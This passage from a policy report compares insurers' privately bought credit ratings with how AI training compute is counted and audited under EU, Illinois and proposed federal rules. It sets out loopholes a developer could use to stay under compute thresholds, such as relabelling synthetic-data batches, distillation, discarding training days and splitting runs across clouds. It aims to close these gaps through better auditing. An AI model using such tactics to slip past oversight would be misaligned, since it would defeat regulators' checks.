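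They then compared about 10,000 privately rated securities with about 76,000 publicly rated ones that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Among bonds with the same rating and similar terms, the privately rated ones paid 1.26 percentage points more interest, which is about the difference between A− and BBB− among public ratings, or three notches. But buyers demand higher interest for bonds that are hard to sell as well as for default risk, and ratings don't measure how easily a bond can be sold. Measured by actual defaults, the gap was about one notch overall and three among investment-grade bonds. Privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted at a rate of 0.43% a year, compared with 0.09% for publicly rated ones. Among junk bonds there was almost no difference.

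The default figures rest on only 64 private issues and 172 public ones that defaulted. The interest gap also varies widely by type of security, from 2.22 points for publicly issued bonds that had only a private rating, to 0.59 for privately placed bonds, to a gap too small to distinguish from zero for privately placed asset-backed securities. Some of the average gap may therefore reflect unusual bonds more than generous ratings.

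Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for the interest rate, private ratings added almost no information about defaults. The insurers seem to have known the risks they were taking and charged for them. If so, they had no reason to feel deceived by the ratings, and they had good reason to want them because the ratings lowered their capital requirements. This fits Opp and colleagues' theory. It is also a case of rating inflation under investor-pays, because the insurers themselves paid for the ratings.

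Three researchers at Columbia Business School reached a similar result in June 2026. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, Li, Oh and Ricciardi found privately rated assets about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. An earlier review by the NAIC compared private ratings with its own staff's assessments. The available estimates are:

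| Source | What it compared | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC review | Private ratings and staff ratings of 109 securities | Three notches |
| Columbia study | Credit losses | Two to three notches |
| Drexler and Polacek | Interest rates | Three notches |
| Drexler and Polacek | Defaults | One notch, or three among safer bonds |

The NAIC's figure is probably too high for private ratings in general. Its staff had rated each of the 109 securities before an agency did, and an insurer satisfied with the staff's rating had little reason to pay for another. The NAIC withdrew the report after complaints from the industry. According to newspaper accounts in an annex published by ESMA, smaller agencies rated securities about three notches higher than the staff did and larger ones about two, so agency size accounts for only part of the difference.

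Agencies dispute the Columbia study. Morningstar told The Royal Gazette that it contained "egregious errors and assumptions". KBRA argued that the study's conclusions depended on assumptions that went beyond the data, according to Private Equity Wire. KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* puts the stability of the agency's private ratings at 96.1% and of its public ratings at 96%. Stability is a poor defence against this charge, because a rating can start too high and never change. The agencies have a better defence in the Columbia researchers' own estimate that accurate ratings would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital, which is less than 1% of the $481 billion at stake.

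That estimate comes from a period with few losses, as did the first defences of the subprime ratings. Rosanes notes in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* that default rates in private credit have since reached record highs. UBS chairman Colm Kelleher had already accused insurers of ratings shopping and called it a "looming systemic risk", according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025). The think tank ICLE disagrees and warns that overly strict rules could raise costs without making insurers safer.

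### Regulators' response in 2026

Egan-Jones, the agency that S&P seemed to fear because no issuer paid it, now advertises itself as a leader in private ratings for firms raising capital. In late 2025 an insurance company asked it for so many ratings before the end of the year that the fees would exceed the limit of 10% of its revenue from one client. Egan-Jones applied for an exemption, which the SEC (2026) refused in March. The agency had known about the limit since 2007, and the SEC had found in 2022 that Egan-Jones had broken it. The SEC also pointed out that outsiders could read KBRA's and Morningstar's ratings of commercial mortgage securities, whereas usually only the client sees a private rating, so nobody else can notice if it is too generous. Egan-Jones criticised the decision, which, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026),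 arose from a single unusual request.

Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that the SEC also doubted whether the firm had enough money and managers to rate more kinds of debt. On 12 August the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones for asset-backed and government securities, a decision that Egan-Jones (2026) said did not affect its existing business. The firm's staffing helps explain the doubts. According to SEC figures for 2023, Egan-Jones had 20 analysts and 14,249 outstanding ratings, or about 710 per analyst, while S&P had about 98 per analyst, excluding government bonds. Some of Egan-Jones's ratings may need less work, but that alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference.

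The same month, the SEC made securities backed by data centres easier to sell by exempting many of these deals from the usual disclosure requirements and from the rule that sellers must keep part of the risk (Trapanick and Carpenter, 2026, *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules*). Investors who receive less information about a security have more reason to rely on its rating.

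The EU's 2009 regulation exempts ratings that an agency prepares for a single client who keeps them private. ESMA has asked agencies, issuers and investors for evidence about such ratings in its *Call for Evidence on the restricted subscription and private credit ratings*.

The NAIC has tightened its rules in stages. Since 2022 insurers have had to submit the rating agency's written reasoning for each private rating, and since 2024 a security without it counts as CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%. Since 1 January 2026 the NAIC's staff and state regulators have been able to contest a rating they think unreasonable. They may compare the security with similar ones that other agencies have rated, check whether it pays suspiciously high interest for its grade, or assess its risk themselves.

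This is closer to a back-check than anything in Dodd-Frank or the EU regulations, because a public body can reject the result as well as inspect the paperwork. Drexler and Polacek's findings suggest that the interest rate will be the most useful test, since market prices predicted defaults when private ratings did not. The regulators would need to allow for how hard each bond is to sell, or they would reject some correct ratings.

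The NAIC is also designing a regular test of agencies' ratings that could lead it to stop accepting ratings from agencies with persistent problems. In September it announced further checks on ratings and valuations (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*) and defended its supervision in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*). By late October life insurers were opposing its separate proposal to change the capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, 2026, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*).

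## How a training-compute figure is calculated and where it could be understated

State insurance regulators who doubt a private rating can compare it with the interest the bond pays. Training compute has no market price, so an auditor has to test a developer's figure in other ways. A large training run leaves records, because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks and somebody pays for the chips and the electricity. But these records mostly show a developer's total computing, whereas a compute threshold applies to the computing used for one model.

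A developer can calculate that part from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it. The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its July guidelines on how it would apply the AI Act.

### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To make a prediction, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a total, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes roughly

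*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

operations. An invented model with 800 billion parameters and 21.6 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (8 × 10^11) × (2.16 × 10^13), or 1.04 × 10^26, just above the American threshold.

An auditor can count the parameters in the finished model but has to get the number of training tokens, *D*, from the developer's logs. That number must include repeats. One model in the European Commission's worked examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

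The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these *P* should be the number in use. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the passage. According to the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the guidelines cite, this work raises the total by a fraction of about *n*/(12*w*), where *n* is the length of the passage in tokens and *w* is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. At a width of 16,384, the increase is 4% for passages of 8,192 tokens and 67% for passages of 131,072.

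The guidelines seem to misstate when developers can ignore this extra work. The test in the 2020 paper compares the length of the passage with the model's width, but the guidelines compare it with the number of parameters. Any large model easily passes the guidelines' version, so a developer could cite it to leave out a good deal of work on long passages. The resulting understatement is limited if such passages make up only a small part of training.

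### Counting from the hardware

The other formula is

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip and *U* the utilisation. Suppose a developer trains the same invented model on 40,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 75 days, or 6.48 million seconds. At full speed they would perform 2.59 × 10^26 operations. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilisation the run comes to 1.04 × 10^26, and at 38% it comes to 0.98 × 10^26. Two percentage points decide whether the model is above the American threshold.

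Experts' assumptions about utilisation differ by much more than two percentage points. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assumed 34% for a large run on Nvidia's H100 chips. The European Commission assumed 50% in its examples, one of which also used H100s. For the invented run, 34% gives 0.88 × 10^26 and 50% gives 1.30 × 10^26. A developer that measures utilisation during training doesn't need to assume a figure, but an auditor without those measurements could defend either result.

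Peak speed can also cause mistakes, because it depends on the precision of the numbers being processed. AI chips typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If one engineer measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak and a colleague multiplies that utilisation by the 16-bit peak, the compute figure will be about half what it should be.

Under the guidelines, every operation counts the same whatever its precision, so developers cannot discount 8-bit arithmetic. The American threshold covers "integer or floating-point operations", so arithmetic on whole numbers counts too. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, and the guidelines do not explain how to treat whole-number arithmetic when a developer uses it for part of the training.

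### The Commission's 30% margin

European developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a compute figure "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate", but they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The European Commission allows the margin partly because some developers have to estimate total compute before training is complete. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, so the first figure is often a forecast.

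If a developer reports 0.99 × 10^25, just under the European threshold, the true total could be almost 1.29 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The developer must report its best judgement, not the lowest number in the range, but an auditor who thought the figure 20% too low would have trouble showing that the developer had broken the guidelines. Assuming 38% utilisation instead of 40% would lower the total by only 5%.

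The margin makes more sense for a forecast made before a run than for a figure calculated after it, when the developer has logs of what happened. The guidelines do not set a tighter margin for finished runs.

### Which operations belong to the model

Both methods require deciding which operations to include. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several listed exceptions. American definitions are shorter. Illinois counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary. California also counts initial training and later modifications, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank's guide to the law. The two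 state definitions make clear that later training counts but leave most other choices open.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers should count all the resources they use to produce the final system, because they can exploit narrower rules. One of the three works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, and the institute's fellowships fund the other two. Earlier recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, were more favourable to developers. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to count work that helped to produce the model but did not directly adjust its parameters.

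### Synthetic data

Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. Generating it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the developer of the invented run, at 38% utilisation, uses an 800-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens and trains on the best tenth. Generating all 5 trillion takes 2 × (8 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 0.08 × 10^26 operations, which raises the total from 0.98 to 1.06 × 10^26 and takes it over the threshold. Counting only the tenth it kept would raise the total to 0.99 × 10^26, still below the threshold.

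The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including samples the developer rejects. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and uses ten must count all 100, because it needed them to select the ten. But the guidelines exclude experiments in generating data "that fail and whose results are discarded". A developer that produces ten batches and trains on one could therefore call the other nine either rejected samples, which count, or failed experiments, which do not. An auditor would have to judge what the developer was trying to do. The American definitions do not mention synthetic data.

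The guidelines also exclude publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its figure simply by publishing its synthetic data before training on it. Casper and colleagues would also exclude free public resources, but suggest that regulators count anything the developer had recently released, for example in the previous six months.

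### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The student can gain many of the teacher's capabilities with far less training. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. Its developer produced it partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million excluded the cost of training R1.

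Suppose a teacher model takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train and its student model takes 2 × 10^25. Neither reaches the American threshold, but their total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training from the student's total, although a developer must still count the compute the teacher uses to write private training data. Casper and colleagues had read the Commission's earlier draft as including the teacher's training, so the final version gave developers an important exemption. American law leaves open whether the teacher's training counts. This matters most when both models are below the threshold or when different companies train them, because in California a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold is already covered.

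*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes that regulators instead adjust for the compute that distillation saves, which it estimates at up to about a factor of ten. A tenfold adjustment would raise the student's figure from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, twice the American threshold. But in one set of experiments the paper cites, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Adjusting for that saving gives only 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. The paper acknowledges that its estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. Adding the teacher's compute would be a cruder correction, but an auditor could check it against the teacher's records.

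### Abandoned and repeated work

If a model starts to get worse during training, engineers may return to a saved version from several days earlier and continue from there. Suppose the invented run loses five of its 75 days this way. At 40% utilisation, all 75 days come to 1.04 × 10^26 operations, but the 70 that led to the final model come to 0.97 × 10^26.

The European Commission does not mention discarded stretches of training. It excludes work that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research, and a discarded stretch seems to fit that description, though it was part of the run itself and not a separate experiment. The Illinois definition includes the original training run, but it is unclear whether that covers a discarded stretch. Casper and colleagues would count it. They acknowledge that basic research is harder to classify, because its results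 may help several models and no company keeps its research fully separate from its products.

Developers also have chips repeat some operations. The prediction step produces intermediate results that are needed again when the chips adjust the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The hardware method can then give a figure a third higher than the model method, even if nobody has made a mistake. Engineers therefore use two measures of utilisation, one that includes repeated operations and one that does not, and an auditor needs to know which one a developer has reported.

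The European Commission excludes operations that are repeated to save memory. That is reasonable if the figure is meant to reflect capability, because two developers could otherwise train identical models and get different totals depending on how much memory their chips had. Casper and colleagues object that the exclusion lets developers leave out work that took place, and they would count even multiplications by zero, which some training methods produce in large numbers. American law bases its threshold on the operations used to train a model. That could include the repeated ones, but the law doesn't mention them.

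### Later training

After the main run, developers usually fine-tune a model on carefully chosen data. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score. The European and American rules both count this later training. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their paper, the American threshold still came from the 2023 executive order, which did not mention fine-tuning.

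They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute increases. In the version they used, the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so cutting the error by 2% requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute. They considered 2% the smallest reliable improvement and rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15%.

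The proposal would have spared the many people who make small changes to existing models. But a developer could have added 0.12 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning to a run of 0.90 × 10^26 and stayed under the threshold, because the addition is only 13%. Counting all later training avoids that problem. This matters more now than when Pistillo and Villalobos cited an estimate that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the main run's compute, because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning.

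In reinforcement learning, a model may write many answers to a problem and learn from only a few. A developer that applies the model formula only to the tokens used for learning will leave out the compute used to write the rest. The European Commission's general rule seems to include that compute, although the guidelines do not discuss it directly. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train separate models that score the answers. In Illinois, an auditor would also have to decide which changes after release are "material".

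Casper and colleagues would exempt training whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute threshold does not discourage such work. Developers might describe ordinary improvements as safety work, so the proposal would require a justification that an auditor could check. The European exemption is narrower, covering tests of the model but not safety training.

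### Models grown from earlier ones

A developer can also enlarge an existing model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. If the first model took 4 × 10^25 operations and the enlarged one took another 7 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the American threshold, but a developer that counted only the second stage would report a figure below it.

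The European Commission counts the compute used to train any parameters the developer reuses, whether the developer enlarges one model or merges several. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also appears to include earlier training, since it refers to changes the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". It is less clear whether that includes training done by another company. If it does, the developer may have to estimate that company's compute, because many companies do not publish the figure.

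Developers can also train a model with less compute and make up for it by letting the finished model work longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per question can replace about 99% of the training compute. The resulting training-compute figure would be correct, so an auditor would have no grounds to object to it. The model would stay below the threshold unless the law changed.

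### Records an auditor could use

Heim and colleagues worked out how cloud companies could verify training compute, and introduced the term "compute accounting" for the process. To find out what records the companies already kept, they read privacy policies and interviewed six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024. The main kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
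|---|---|---|
| Allocation logs and bills | How many chips a developer had, and for how long | How hard the chips worked, or on which model |
| Chip inventories | The number and type of chips at a site | What the chips did, or whether there are more elsewhere |
| Counters inside the chips | How many operations the chips performed | Which operations belonged to the model |
| Network traffic | Which chips worked together | The number of operations |
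| Power use | When the chips were busy | An exact count, because power does not rise in step with operations |

Bills are the hardest records for a customer to falsify, because the cloud company produces them. They also set an upper limit on compute. If the hypothetical run used 40,000 chips for 75 days, it cannot have exceeded 2.59 × 10^26 operations. Counters give a tighter and more useful limit, but reading them may require special software and access to the machines.

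An auditor can also compare the two methods. If the developer reports 0.60 × 10^26 from the model's design, the bills imply a utilisation of 23%, which should prompt questions about what the chips were doing the rest of the time. A report of 0.97 × 10^26 implies 37%, which looks normal. The comparison should therefore catch large understatements but not small ones, which could be enough to bring a developer just over the threshold below it.

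The developer could try to disguise its work. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified the type of AI model running on a set of chips with 95% accuracy, but the researchers testing it ran most of the programs themselves, and nobody was trying to fool them. A developer could change a program to make its network traffic or power use look different, though this would probably slow the program down.

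A more basic problem is that developers can divide a run between cloud companies. If two companies each supplied half of the invented run, each would see only about 0.52 × 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues suggest recording the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total operations, so that a company notices a customer with enough chips for a very large run even if the customer does only part of the run there.

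*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers a possible American limit on how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers, and proposes that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Each company would calculate every customer's total with the hardware formula, compare it with the hours it had billed, and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce such audits in about a year, but rate their effectiveness as medium. A company that had not measured utilisation would use a standard assumption. That may be good enough for a limit on sales, but if a model is close to a training threshold, the assumption could determine whether it counts as over the threshold.

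Cloud records are less independent when a developer owns its data centres or has close ties to the company that does. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply in those cases, but the developer or its partner would then keep the records the auditor relies on.

### Counting the chips

An auditor who doesn't trust the bills can visit the data centre and count the chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the serial numbers of a random sample against the inventory. Because inspectors can be deceived, they also advise verifying people's identities and testing whether the equipment works. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working copies bearing manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, and one of them allegedly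 posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

A developer that wanted to understate its compute would need to hide working chips rather than display false ones, and counting the chips in one building does not reveal those in another. Sales records may be more useful, because an auditor could compare the number of chips a developer has bought with the number it has declared. These records can also be incomplete or false, since resellers handle many of the chips and documents can be forged.

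### Accounting for a whole data centre

Another approach is to require the operator to keep a register of every job its chips perform. An inspector verifies enough of the register to show that the unverified chip time was too short for a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes this approach for treaties between countries, but notes that many of its methods could apply to domestic regulation.

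Suppose a data centre has 100,000 of the invented chips and an inspector examines 75 days of their use, or 7.5 million chip-days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. If the inspector can verify that more than 61% of the capacity went to other work, the data centre cannot have hosted a secret run of that size. But suppose the operator declares a run of 0.97 × 10^26 operations. If the run actually reached the 10^26 threshold, the undeclared operations would have taken only about 87,000 chip-days, or 1.2% of capacity. To rule that out, the inspector would have to verify almost 99% of what the chips did. The method is therefore much better at detecting a secret run than an understated figure for a declared one.

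To verify a job, the inspector could repeat parts of it in another data centre and check that the results match. This would also expose a false parameter or token count. Repeating the work requires access to the developer's code and parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the second data centre. That trust should be easier to establish between a company and its own government than between the United States and China, the case Scher and Thiergart mainly had in mind.

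Repeated operations also complicate this approach. A chip that recalculates results to save memory performs more operations than the job needs, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could use the difference to hide other work. They also doubt power readings, since an operator might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model by running it 20% more slowly. An inspector could counter this by reading the code once, recording its power use, and watching for later changes. Interviews and whistleblower protection require no new technology, and employees may know about a discarded run or an unusual calculation that no meter would record.

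Future chips might track training compute themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its work. These second processors could jointly certify that a model had used less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact amount. Nobody has built a complete system of this kind. Even if it worked perfectly, somebody would still have to program it with a rule for whether to count compute used on discarded training, synthetic data and teacher models.

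### What the records fix and what is left to opinion

Suppose the developer of the invented run applies the European exclusions to the American threshold, and that its chips spent a fifth of their operations repeating earlier calculations. Its figure might develop like this:

| Step | Total so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips at full speed for 75 days | 2.59 × 10^26 | Bills, allocation logs and inventories |
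| Operations the chips performed, at 50% of full speed | 1.30 × 10^26 | Counters inside the chips |
| Without repeated operations | 1.04 × 10^26 | The training code and a short test run |
| Without five days of discarded training | 0.97 × 10^26 | Training logs, and a view on whether that work counts |

Two competent auditors with full access should agree closely on the first two totals, on how many operations the chips repeated, and on how many days of training the developer discarded. They could still disagree about whether to subtract the repeated operations or the discarded training, because no American rule settles it. The model is below the threshold only if the developer may subtract both. Adding the compute used to generate private synthetic data could put it back above, if the auditor thinks American law includes that compute.

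This disagreement is much narrower than the one between rating agencies, whose estimates of default correlation for the same pool differed by more than half. But near a threshold, even a small disagreement can change which side a run falls on. Suppose honest auditors' estimates of a run of 1.04 × 10^26 operations have a standard deviation of 5%. By the same arithmetic as for rating shopping, a developer that asks three of them and uses the lowest estimate will get a figure about 4% too low on average, or just under 10^26. An auditor could also search harder for operations to exclude than for operations to add, much as S&P's analysts looked for corrections that helped the client on the Vertical CDO.

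Casper and colleagues recommend that developers make such choices visible by submitting an itemised report, in which they describe each activity's purpose, show the calculation, and justify any estimate or exclusion. A second auditor could then add the five discarded days back and see that the total exceeds 10^26. With only the final figure of 0.97 × 10^26, the auditor would have to repeat the whole investigation to discover that the days were missing.

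## How AI auditors are chosen and paid under current laws and contracts

An itemised compute report is useful only if someone independent reads it. American lawmakers have started to write rules for outside audits of AI developers. These rules address many of the problems that arose between issuers and rating agencies by setting out who picks the assessor, who pays, who sees the result first and what the assessor has to check. So far, lawmakers have given little attention to the compute figure itself.

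### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), describes the law as very similar to California's and New York's apart from the audits.

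The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year, from 1 January 2028, to audit their compliance with section 10 of the act. That section requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on each new frontier model, and avoid false statements about those risks. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, counting affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

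The developer chooses the auditor, and no official has a say. The act does not create a licence or a list of approved firms. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which the act does not identify, and must have experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models.

Under the Illinois act, the developer may also pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays may not depend on the result. This removes the contingent fee, which tempts rating agencies to inflate ratings in Bolton and colleagues' model. The act forbids the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other.

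The finished report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It therefore cannot suppress a finished report the way a bond issuer could suppress an unwelcome rating. But the act does not stop the developer from reading drafts or ending the engagement before the report is finished, and does not require it to disclose how many auditors it approached.

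The developer decides what to redact from the audit report. It may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it must describe and justify what it removed. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version, and the audit clause gives them no right to demand an unredacted one. Legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts those in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests.

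Auditors are allowed to see all the material they reasonably need. The developer can require them to read it on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These precautions are understandable for secrets as valuable as a model's parameters, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to repeat the work, because the first would have few records to hand over.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to obtain an audit. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor that signs a careless report faces no penalty under the act, although the lead auditor must certify the results by name.

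### Who checks whether the law applies

The act's 10^26 figure for training compute appears only in its definitions, where it determines which companies the law covers. Section 10 does not mention training compute. The auditor checks whether a covered developer has met its duties, so the audit begins only after someone, initially the developer itself, has decided that the developer is above the threshold.

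In the hypothetical training run, the developer reduced its count from 1.04 × 10^26 operations to 0.97 × 10^26 by leaving out five days of discarded training. If this is its largest model, the developer is not a frontier developer by its own count and need not hire an auditor, so no independent party would examine the five days it left out.

The attorney general could still argue that the developer was above the threshold and had failed to obtain an audit. The run used 40,000 chips for 75 days, or 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than 1% of that. The attorney general would also need a reason to investigate. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly statement with the state giving their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it does not have to include a compute figure. The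 emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement or to correct false information in it, but a developer that thinks it is below the threshold would not file.

Employees might alert the state to violations, but the act protects only whistleblowers responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the training logs may not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies. The act's whistleblower provisions also do not mention the auditor's staff.

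An auditor of a developer that is already covered might come across the compute figure indirectly. The developer must publish a report on every new frontier model, so an auditor checking for missing reports has to ask why the developer's other models do not count as frontier models. The developer's safety plan might also base the timing of model tests on compute, and an auditor checking compliance with the plan would then have to check the figure. Neither check is certain to happen, because an auditor could reasonably take the developer's list of frontier models as a starting point.

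### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a national system with two kinds of outside review. The first is a yearly compliance audit, and much of its wording matches the Illinois law. The second would require only the biggest developers to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Both would apply only to developers that have passed 10^26 operations. The bill's revenue and spending tests cover the previous three years.

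| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal review by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What the assessor checks | Compliance with section 10 of the act | Compliance with the developer's own safety plan | Whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate |
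| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Whether the fee may depend on the result | No | No | Left to later regulations |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the government, simultaneously |
| Minimum frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Every six months |

The federal compliance audit is narrower than the one in Illinois. An Illinois auditor must check all the duties in section 10, including the reports on new models, while a federal auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own plan. The federal auditor would therefore not check the compute figure indirectly by looking for missing model reports. However, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the plans and could perhaps require each plan to explain how the developer counts compute, in which case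 the auditor would have to check that the developer had followed that method.

The spending test would also exempt many of the companies with the most to gain from a small undercount. At the assumed price, a run just above the threshold costs $144 million, far less than the $1 billion a developer must have spent before the audit duty applies. A company catching up with the leaders could train a model at the threshold and have to report to the government without needing an audit. A large technology company that came late to AI would be more likely to meet the test, because the bill also counts its affiliates' revenue and spending.

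The bill's definition of training compute also has a gap, because it may not cover enlarging an existing model. The definition counts the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" of an earlier model. But elsewhere the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Such changes may need no training, and enlarging a model, which needs a great deal of it, is not obviously a change in deployment. A developer that spent 4 × 10^25 operations on one model and 7 × 10^25 on enlarging it could therefore argue that the two amounts should not be added together and that the result is not a frontier model. The Under Secretary could settle the point in the criteria for "substantial modification", which the bill would require within 180 days of enactment.

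### What a licensed verifier would have to do

The bill leaves most of the rules on an IVO's independence to the Under Secretary. An applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and regulations would require it to report its sources of funding and revenue. The bill does not specify who pays an IVO, but presumably a developer that has to retain one would. The bill bans fees that depend on the result only in its section on compliance audits, though the Under Secretary could extend the ban to IVOs.

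It may be hard to find assessors that are independent of the industry that pays them. Very few companies have $5 billion in revenue and have spent $10 billion on AI, so an IVO might have two or three clients. An IVO funded by equal fees from developers would need at least eleven clients to meet the SEC's 10% limit for rating agencies, or fewer if it had a large business outside AI. In Mathis and colleagues' model, reputation disciplines the assessor under that same condition. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on the number of IVOs and on threats to their independence.

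An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not persuade it to soften the final report before the government saw it. But the bill would not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first. After the report, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of the proposed fixes. The IVO would send that opinion to the developer, which would pass it to the Under Secretary with its own summary of the findings. A developer that misrepresented the findings could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

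Officials would have better access than in Illinois. They could read an IVO's unredacted report and the supporting material on request, and could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions in the public version that seemed too broad. An IVO would have to describe in its report any material limits the developer placed on its access. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use, so a developer would have a large stake in an IVO's opinion.

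The bill's rule on licences goes further than anything the SEC or ESMA can do to an agency whose ratings prove wrong. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

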